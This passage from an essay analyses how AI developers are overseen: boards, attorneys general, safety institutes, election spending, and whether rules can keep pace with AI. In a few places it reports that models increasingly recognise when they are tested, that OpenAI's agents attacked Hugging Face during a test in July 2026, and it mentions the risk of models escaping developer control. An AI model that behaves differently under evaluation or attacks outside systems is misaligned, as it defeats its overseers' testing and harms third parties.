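It's less clear that the reversal made OpenAI less safe. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old directors had acted within their authority, but Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal, and the dispute was about trust, not product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If that's true, the dispute over trust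 was also partly about safety, because a board can't check safety precautions if its only source is a chief executive it doesn't believe. Bret Taylor, the new chair, cited the review in response. OpenAI hasn't published the full report.

Toner and McCauley concluded in an essay for *The Economist* that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". OpenAI's board also made its own position worse by not explaining itself on the first day. If it had, some employees might have taken its side, or at least waited before signing the letter threatening to quit. But even a better-prepared board would have had a problem, because almost all of OpenAI's value depended on people who could leave.

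Staff can also push in the other direction. Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million gift to an industry campaign group in 2026 after an outcry from OpenAI's employees, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Employees of several developers also signed the July 2026 letter asking for a slowdown. Developers depend on staff who are hard to replace, which gives those staff power over them.

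### The attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that has to balance a stated public purpose against its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit that controlled the subsidiary would have kept shares in it but lost control. Investors wanted the change, and SoftBank could cut its part of a $40 billion funding round if OpenAI didn't finish restructuring by the end of 2025.

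Attorneys general supervise charities in the United States. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so Bonta and Delaware's Kathy Jennings could both have gone to court to stop the plan.

A coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits petitioned Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, first to investigate OpenAI's plan to convert to a for-profit company and then to act. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, Geoffrey Hinton and others asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the nonprofit in charge, in the open letter "Not For Private Gain". Competitors also opposed the conversion. Elon Musk had already sued OpenAI, and Meta had written to Bonta urging him to block it.

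On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control of the company after all. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The restructuring went through on 28 October, after Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, stated that she didn't object and California's, Rob Bonta, signed an agreement with the company.

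| What the outside groups wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit keeps control | Won: it appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| The mission comes before profit | Partly won: directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security |
| Someone can stop an unsafe release | Won: the nonprofit's safety committee can halt one |
| The attorneys general keep watching | Won: OpenAI must give notice of major changes to its governance |
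| An independent nonprofit board | Mostly lost: nearly the same people sit on both boards, though at least two must differ within a year |
| Caps on investors' profits | Lost: investors now hold ordinary shares |
| The charity keeps its full claim on OpenAI's future value | Lost: it received a stake of about 26 percent |

The groups had more success in influencing who controls the company than who gets the money. Under the old structure, the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The caps are now gone and investors keep the full value of their shares, which could cost the nonprofit a great deal of money.

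Some of the victories are also smaller than they look. In 2024, OpenAI had already given its safety committee the power to delay releases, so the attorneys general mainly made that power harder to remove. The committee may also be reluctant to use the power, because most of its members sit on the company's board.

Still, OpenAI gave up something it had publicly asked for, and said its talks with the attorneys general were one reason. It's harder to say how much the outside groups contributed. The attorneys general had their own lawyers and might have demanded the same terms without any petition. The groups probably made the first plan politically harder to approve, and they gave officials a list of specific demands to negotiate over.

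### Institutes that need permission to test

The British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023 to test frontier models. Neither institute could require a company to hand over a model. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers still hadn't given the British institute access to models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute that August, and by the end of the year the two institutes had tested new models from both companies before release.

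Then the British and American governments changed their institutes' missions. In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and said it wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and also told the center to oppose burdensome foreign rules on American technology. Both institutes kept testing for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

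President Trump's election and his administration's hostility to the phrase "AI safety" explain the American institute's new name and duties well enough. Capture by developers is a poor explanation, because in October 2024 several of the largest AI companies joined in asking Congress to make the institute permanent. They may have liked it because it couldn't force them to do anything, but that isn't evidence that they wanted its duties changed.

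The institutes' need for company consent is a more plausible source of influence. An institute that publishes a harsh report has to ask the same company for access to its next model, and the company can say no. There's no public evidence that either institute has softened a finding for this reason. Such evidence probably wouldn't exist even if companies had influenced the testing, because a tester who expected trouble could agree to a narrower test.

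According to Crowell & Moring, Trump ordered a voluntary system in June 2026 for the government to examine frontier models before release, apparently because of their cybersecurity risks. Until the administration publishes its framework for these reviews, outsiders can't tell which companies took part or whether any review changed a release.

Calling the tests "voluntary" may also overstate how free companies are to refuse. Export controls took Anthropic's two models offline that same month, which gives other developers a strong reason to accept a request for a test. The threat of similar controls could make testers more effective, but it also lets officials press a company for reasons unrelated to safety.

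### Elections and lobbying

Companies and their executives can also try to choose who oversees them. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It supports light federal rules that would override state laws. Its first filing with the Federal Election Commission, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), shows that it had received $50.3 million by the end of 2025. Half came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and almost all the rest from Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. NOTUS reported that the group said it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the same period. That figure includes money raised by nonprofits that don't have to disclose their donors, and perhaps some pledges.

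A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules. Its parent, the nonprofit Public First Action, claimed to have raised $80 million by June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later attributed half of the $80 million to Anthropic, which suggests that the company gave about another $20 million after June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. Even so, a gift that pays for a group's other work can free up other donors' money for campaigns.

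Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and Citation Needed's *Public First* add up the official filings. The other figures below come from NDTV Profit.

| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Spent for or against federal candidates, official filings | $37.3 million by late November | $23.3 million by late October |
| Total midterm spending, as reported elsewhere | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
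| Spent on Alex Bores, official filings | $8.2 million against him | $13.2 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The filings cover only direct spending on federal candidates, which probably explains part of the gap between the first two rows. They leave out, for example, the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida. Much of Public First's money is hard to trace to a donor. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that its parent nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC. This secrecy is awkward for groups that want AI companies to disclose more, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* urges them to name their donors.

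Bores, the assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, lost the Democratic primary for a New York City congressional seat in June to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote to his 35. Bores was the only candidate Leading the Future had opposed by then. The group's ads attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir, although Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the group's donors.

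Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* gives good reasons to doubt that the result was a success for the industry, though it looks like one. Lasher was always the favorite. The retiring congressman and Governor Hochul endorsed him, and Michael Bloomberg provided at least $10 million of support. The prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10 percent chance when Leading the Future entered the race and 31 percent the day before the vote. The attacks made Bores nationally known and drew more than $19 million from groups on his side, over twice what Leading the Future spent. The campaign against him may have helped him, or it may have kept him from winning, and one race isn't enough to tell which.

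Leading the Future may have attacked Bores mainly to deter other politicians from backing AI safety bills. The crypto industry had used the same method in 2024, when it spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown. Election results wouldn't show this kind of influence, but if the attack on Bores persuaded ten legislators not to sponsor a safety bill, it was worth $8 million to the group even if it had no effect on the vote in New York.

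Leading the Future's high success rate in November is very weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. A group that backs 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning and eight who each have an even chance should expect 42 wins (38 plus four), even if it changes no votes. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 races. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

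Leading the Future did take a risk in South Carolina, where its network spent $5.2 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate who lost. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) identifies this as the AI groups' largest bet of the general election. The money doesn't reliably buy loyalty either. Byron Donalds, whom the group helped become governor of Florida, endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Lasher said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either AI company involved in his race.

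Ordinary lobbying involves less money than election spending. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta, which also lobbies on many issues besides AI, reported about $24 million. The Brockmans' 2025 gifts to Leading the Future were 14 times OpenAI's 2024 lobbying budget. Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The Brennan Center notes that Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia also gave $1 million each to Trump's inauguration.

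Personal access may matter more than any of these sums. Nvidia had no political action committee, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had built a close relationship with Trump and lobbied for months to sell advanced chips to China. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the company's H200 chips, according to Lau and colleagues. This loosened a limit on Chinese developers, who need such chips to train large models. The timing suggests that Huang's lobbying helped, but Trump also had his own motive, because he said the government would take a quarter of the revenue. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

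### Why legal power helped some overseers and not others

OpenAI's board and the two attorneys general both had legal power over the company, but delay hurt the board and not the attorneys general. Each day the board held out, more of the staff prepared to leave, and the directors risked being left in charge of a company with no employees. The attorneys general could have taken another year without losing anything, while OpenAI risked losing investors' money if the delay lasted beyond December 2025. The charities and former employees could not stop the restructuring themselves, but they could press the officials who had the power to stop it.

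The safety institutes had no legal power and were short of time. A company that refuses a test can still release its model, so companies had little reason to fight over the institutes. A minister could also rename an institute and change its duties without passing a law. Pressure on such a body may succeed easily, but it achieves little because the body couldn't have restrained a developer anyway.

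Delay in Congress used to favor the industry, since no new law meant no new limits. NDTV Profit notes that a determined opponent can block or dilute a federal bill much more easily than supporters can pass one. But once California, New York and Illinois had passed their own laws, inaction in Congress left those laws in place. Leading the Future wants a federal law to override them, so it also needs 60 votes in the Senate. State laws may therefore have helped their supporters in a second way, by making the industry the side that has to win a vote. This gives the industry and its allies a reason to try to stop state laws before they pass, as the White House did with its letter against Utah's bill.

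This explanation is rough because it rests on so few cases. The board's silence about its reasons might explain its defeat equally well. WilmerHale's full report would help distinguish between these explanations, especially if it included the directors' messages from that weekend and showed whether they gave in because of the threatened departures or because they had lost confidence in their case.

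The most useful records on the restructuring would be the successive drafts of the terms OpenAI negotiated with Bonta and Jennings. If a condition first appeared after a petition asked for it, and OpenAI had resisted it until then, the outside groups would deserve much of the credit for it. Minutes of the nonprofit's safety committee would show whether the committee's power to halt releases has any practical effect, including whether it had a part in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

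The safety institutes could publish a log of each model they asked to test, with the date they got access, their recommendations and the model's release date. The log would show whether companies grant less access after an unfavorable report, without exposing dangerous details.

Votes in the new Congress could show whether the campaign money changed members' positions. Researchers could compare votes on overriding state AI laws between members Leading the Future backed and similar members it didn't. They would have to use the positions candidates held before the spending began, because the group chose people who already agreed with it. If a member who supported state laws in 2025 votes to override them in 2027, researchers would have reason to examine that member's calendar and correspondence. If the backed members vote as they had said they would, the money may have helped elect people who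 agreed with the group, but it probably didn't change their positions.

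## Does AI change too fast for these mechanisms?

State attorneys general won concessions from OpenAI partly because they could wait. Waiting is riskier for people who write rules for AI models, because the models may be very different by the time a rule takes effect. Rapid changes in AI have already made some thresholds and tests less useful. But in both California and Britain, political decisions caused the longest delays.

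### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, describes a pacing problem "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). According to his chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), this gap leaves some technologies under obsolete rules and others with no meaningful oversight.

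The British scholar David Collingridge described a related dilemma in 1980. Society can easily change a technology while it is new, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which acting early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

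AI could be worse than Collingridge's typical case, because people may come to depend on it before anyone understands its dangers. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week by early 2026. The Associated Press reports in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that President Trump sees the industry as an engine of the American stock market.

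*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares the dilemma with forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that regulators often caught up. They did so most easily when they already understood how a harm worked, as with exhaust from new cars. Nuclear accidents were harder to predict, but it helped that there were few plants, that competent organizations ran them, and that almost everyone wanted strict controls. Regulators struggled most with newly discovered kinds of harm and with loosely defined technologies, a group in which the article includes AI.

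Frontier AI has some features of the easy cases. Officials already understand how biological weapons hurt people, and only a few companies train the most capable models. But officials are much less familiar with the danger of a model escaping its developer's control, and people disagree about whether AI needs strict controls. Catching up later also works only if the early damage is limited. Cities could clean up their air after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but it might not be possible to repair the damage from an AI catastrophe.

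### How far AI moved while California wrote a law

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and its successor, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, about 23 months later. If some measure of AI capability doubles every d months, then in t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d).

The usual measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. More recent estimates of the doubling time are close to four months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives "roughly every four months", and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time.

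| Period | Months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 introduced to SB 53 in effect | 23 | 54-fold | 10-fold |
| SB 1047 introduced to January 2025, when it could have taken effect | 11 | 7-fold | 3-fold |
| British promise of binding AI rules to the end of November 2026 | 28 | 128-fold | 16-fold |
| A three-year freeze on state laws | 36 | 512-fold | 35-fold |

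If a model could manage a five-minute task when Wiener introduced his bill, its successor could have managed a task of about four and a half hours at the faster rate, or 50 minutes at the slower one. This range may be too narrow, because METR's January estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2024 was 89 days, which would mean growth of more than 200-fold. METR later lowered its values for recent models by up to 20 percent.

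These numbers are a poor measure of risk. A model that can handle tasks 54 times longer isn't 54 times more dangerous. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so progress on them may be weak evidence of a model's ability to help make biological weapons, and the measure ignores safeguards and who can use a model. A large improvement might add almost no danger, but even a small one could add a great deal if it let a model guide a novice past the hardest step in making a weapon. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so the later rows of the table are extrapolations.

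Part of the delay in California came from Newsom's veto of SB 1047, which added about a year. The legislature had passed the bill in less than seven months, and it could have taken effect in January 2025 if he had signed it. At the faster rate, AI's time horizon grew another eightfold during the added year.

### How a rule goes out of date

Legislators like computing thresholds because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, and more operations have usually produced a more capable model. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek said in its December 2024 technical report that its V3 model had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments). The standard estimate of training operations is six times the product of these two numbers, or about 3.3 × 10^24.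 A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and reported results comparable to those of OpenAI's o1, one of the best models then available.

R1's training used about a thirtieth of California's threshold of 10^26 operations and a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. These thresholds would have missed R1 whether or not it was dangerous.

Bengio and colleagues write that improvements increasingly come after a model's initial training, both from refining it and from letting it use more computing power on each answer. SB 53's threshold counts the operations used to refine a model, but not those the model uses to answer questions. A company could therefore make a model considerably more capable without bringing it closer to the threshold.

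When computing gets cheaper, a threshold in dollars can exclude models it would once have covered. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If those prices fell by a quarter, a training run that used to cost $120 million would cost $90 million, and the bill would no longer cover an equally capable model. Cheaper computing has the opposite effect under a threshold in operations, because more companies can afford to cross it.

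Tests go out of date too. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. The model scored so high on most of the company's automated tests for this ability that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out the danger. It relied mainly on a survey of its own staff instead, according to the model's system card. Tests can also become less useful before a model reaches the top score, because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. Nat Purser of AVERI told the Associated Press that it's "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing".

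If a rule requires safeguards only when a test shows danger, a company can avoid them once the test is saturated and no longer informative. A rule that requires safeguards unless a test rules danger out becomes stricter instead, because the company can no longer use the test to show that safeguards are unnecessary. Several developers applied this stricter standard in 2025, releasing models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A regulator could require the same without knowing which tests will still work in two years.

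An agreement's membership can also go out of date. Inflection AI was one of the seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight months later, Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff, and Inflection stopped competing to build leading models. xAI, which launched the same month as the commitments and never signed them, became a frontier developer.

But this turnover has been fairly slow. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia had all signed the 2023 commitments by September of that year, and they are five of the six signatories of the 2026 White House Accord. Speed probably threatens agreements more by lowering the discount factor in the race game than through turnover, since companies expect fewer rounds before one of them takes a decisive lead. The rivalry between the United States and China explains DeepSeek's absence from both agreements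 better than the speed of AI progress does.

### Fast progress also alarms governments

Rapid change in AI can also make governments act sooner, because it produces incidents that frighten people. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026.

| Response | Date | Time since the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act | 23 July | 10 days |
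| Six companies sign the White House Accord | 29 September | 11 weeks |
| California sues OpenAI | 16 November | 18 weeks |
| Congress passes a frontier safety law | Not by 4 December | More than 20 weeks |

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, and the Accord followed ten weeks later. The attack probably helped bring about the Accord, since Amodei cited it in his September essay on slowing down, though Zuckerberg's reported conversation with Trump may have mattered more. Ten weeks is quick for a government, but the agreement was voluntary and required little of the companies.

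Congress moved quickly on AI bills until they needed a floor vote. In mid-September, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed their leaders for a vote on an AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Saxena counted 11 AI bills that had cleared House committees over the summer, none of which had reached the floor. Alarm about AI can also lead to measures that do not directly limit what models can do. In November, for example, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to Crowell & Moring.

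Legislators who act quickly can also miss the problem. Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so they had probably written most of it already. The bill excludes incidents during structured tests and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill apparently wouldn't have covered it. California's lawsuit took longer but addressed the attack, because it relied on old laws about deception and public nuisance that don't depend on how AI works.

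### Britain's missing bill

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government said it would place binding requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models. Journalists had expected the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative program, to name an AI bill, but it didn't (Bird & Bird, *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*). The next speech, in May 2026, included bills on cybersecurity, health data and digital IDs, but no AI bill (Jones 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*).

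Andy Burnham became prime minister that July. In September more than 70 members of Parliament asked him to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, but the government replied that a ban wasn't the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, found no new power, timetable or duty on developers in his plans (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

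The speed of AI development could explain some of this delay. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government has had trouble agreeing which risks the rules should address. The risks have also changed. Burnham told Parliament in November that AI systems which improve themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". A bill written in 2024 might have included little about them.

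But a simple duty to let the AI Security Institute test models before release would have been useful in 2024 and still would be now. California, New York and the EU passed laws despite facing the same technology. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration, a reason unrelated to how fast models were improving. The delay therefore looks mostly political, though not necessarily foolish. Most frontier developers are foreign, and they could withhold their models from Britain if its rules were much stricter than other countries' rules.

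Alarm has since prompted Burnham to act too. Tom Ough of the website UnHerd attributes the change to a cyberattack on Britain's welfare department and a warning letter from the AI Security Institute (quoted in The Week, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). Burnham said the attackers used AI tools (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). He responded by setting up a cabinet committee on AI and proposing a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 summit in November 2027. His government wants international agreement before it introduces its own law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

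The summit is a year away, enough time for AI's time horizon to grow eightfold at the faster rate or about threefold at the slower one. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists incident reporting and independent checks among the compact's aims. American states have already written both into law, so Britain doesn't need another year to work out what such a law could require, though it may have good diplomatic reasons to wait.

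### Rules designed to keep up

Marchant's answer to the pacing problem is soft law, meaning guidelines, codes and private standards that no court directly enforces. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he argues that it's quicker to write and easier to revise than binding law. He also reports that about two-thirds of the 634 soft law programs for AI that he and a colleague studied had no public mechanism to ensure they delivered what they promised. Soft law worked better when someone enforced it indirectly, as leading journals do by refusing to publish stem cell research that ignores agreed standards. Marchant concedes that this is harder when following the guidelines would hurt a company's profits, which is often true of frontier safety.

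Under delegated rulemaking, the legislature sets the goal and an agency writes and updates the detailed rules, which still have legal force. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recommends this for cases where officials have to act before they know much, although it moves power from elected politicians to experts. But agencies can be slow. After Biden's October 2023 executive order, the Commerce Department took more than ten months just to propose its reporting rule, longer than California's legislature took to pass SB 1047. Agencies also need people who understand AI models, and the American center that tests these models receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

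Adjustable thresholds seem more promising, because changing one number is a small task. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission change the computing threshold and apply the stricter duties to a particular model below it, so an efficient model like R1 could still be covered. Under California's SB 53, officials only recommend changes to the legislature every year. An adjustable threshold still depends on someone noticing that a small training run has produced a capable model, which is a good reason to pair it with outside testing.

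Licensed evaluators can replace a test that has become too easy without waiting for a new law, and a government can revoke the license of an evaluator that is too lenient with its clients. The Food and Drug Administration similarly lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a plan for future changes and how it will test them. If the agency approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again each time. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives this regime its highest rating for accountability. But most of the devices it covers are narrow systems whose performance reviewers can still judge, and the agency had not authorized any generative AI device. A frontier model could gain an ability that its developer did not foresee when writing the plan.

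Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a rule, but if Congress can't agree on a replacement, the rule lapses without a vote. When a duty to report incidents lapses, companies no longer have to report them, while the end of a ban on state regulation gives states their powers back. If a legislature often fails to act, it makes more sense to put expiry dates on limits to regulation than on safety duties.

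Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, seems to think that even the second kind of expiry date can come too late. Keith reported that he said of a proposed freeze on state laws, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." At the rates in the table above, AI's time horizon would grow between 35-fold and 512-fold during the freeze, so his remark is reasonable by that measure. It applies even more strongly to the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which sets no end date for its limits on states.

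But the remark would apply equally to a Utah law that nobody updated. It's an argument for being able to revise rules, and states have an advantage over Congress only if they revise theirs. Utah's legislature meets every year, so it can do this regularly. Some duties also need little revision. Protecting whistleblowers and reporting serious incidents made sense in 2023 and probably will in 2029, whereas a list of approved tests could be useless within a year.

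### Are flexible rules easier to weaken?

If officials can tighten a rule quickly, they can usually loosen it quickly too. The cases so far lend considerable support to this objection. Companies can rewrite their own safety frameworks at will and have mostly loosened their old promises, and Trump revoked Biden's order with a single signature. By contrast, the EU's duties on frontier models, which only a new law could delay, have survived.

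These cases differ in other ways, so they don't prove that flexibility caused the weakening. Biden's order, for example, faced a successor who had promised to repeal it. But the cases do suggest that loosening a rule should be harder than tightening it.

The FRONTIER Act gets this backward for coverage, because the Commerce Department could raise its thresholds but not lower them. Allowing it only to lower them would protect the public better but would also make mistakes hard to undo, the danger Bengio and colleagues associate with acting too early. A reasonable compromise would let an agency tighten a rule quickly but require it to publish its evidence and wait, say, 90 days before loosening one. Companies would still get relief from a bad rule, and critics would have time to object to the change.

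### How to tell speed from politics

If speed is the main problem, technical rules should fail more often than procedural rules with similar political support. SB 53 has both a technical rule, its computing threshold, and procedural rules that require companies to report incidents and protect whistleblowers. If by 2029 the threshold misses several of the most dangerous models while companies still follow the procedural rules, that would suggest speed is the problem. Politics would be the better explanation if legislators had also weakened the reporting duties.

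Governments can be slow to regulate even when a technology is changing less quickly than frontier AI. Marchant recalls some people insisting that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. Fifteen years later the United States still had no law specific to it, although nothing in that field was doubling every four months. The EU's high-risk rules were also late, partly because standards bodies took too long to write standards for products such as hiring tools.

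It's hard to tell from AI alone whether fast change or weak institutions limit these mechanisms, because the fastest-moving models are also under some of the weakest institutions. Rost has the same difficulty comparing six forms of AI oversight. Oversight is under more strain where models are more capable relative to the people overseeing them, but the cause may be bad design.

A slowdown in AI progress would help to separate the effect of speed from other causes of delay. If models barely improved for a year and Congress then passed a bill that members had shelved because they feared it would soon be obsolete, speed would deserve much of the blame. It would not deserve much if the same committees were still arguing about jurisdiction after that year.

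Britain's unpublished draft bills might provide evidence sooner. If ministers kept starting again because new models had made the last draft useless, the pace of AI would be a good excuse for the delay. Politics would be the likelier cause if the drafts stayed much the same while ministers waited for Washington, or if the Manchester Compact were signed in November 2027 and there was still no British bill.
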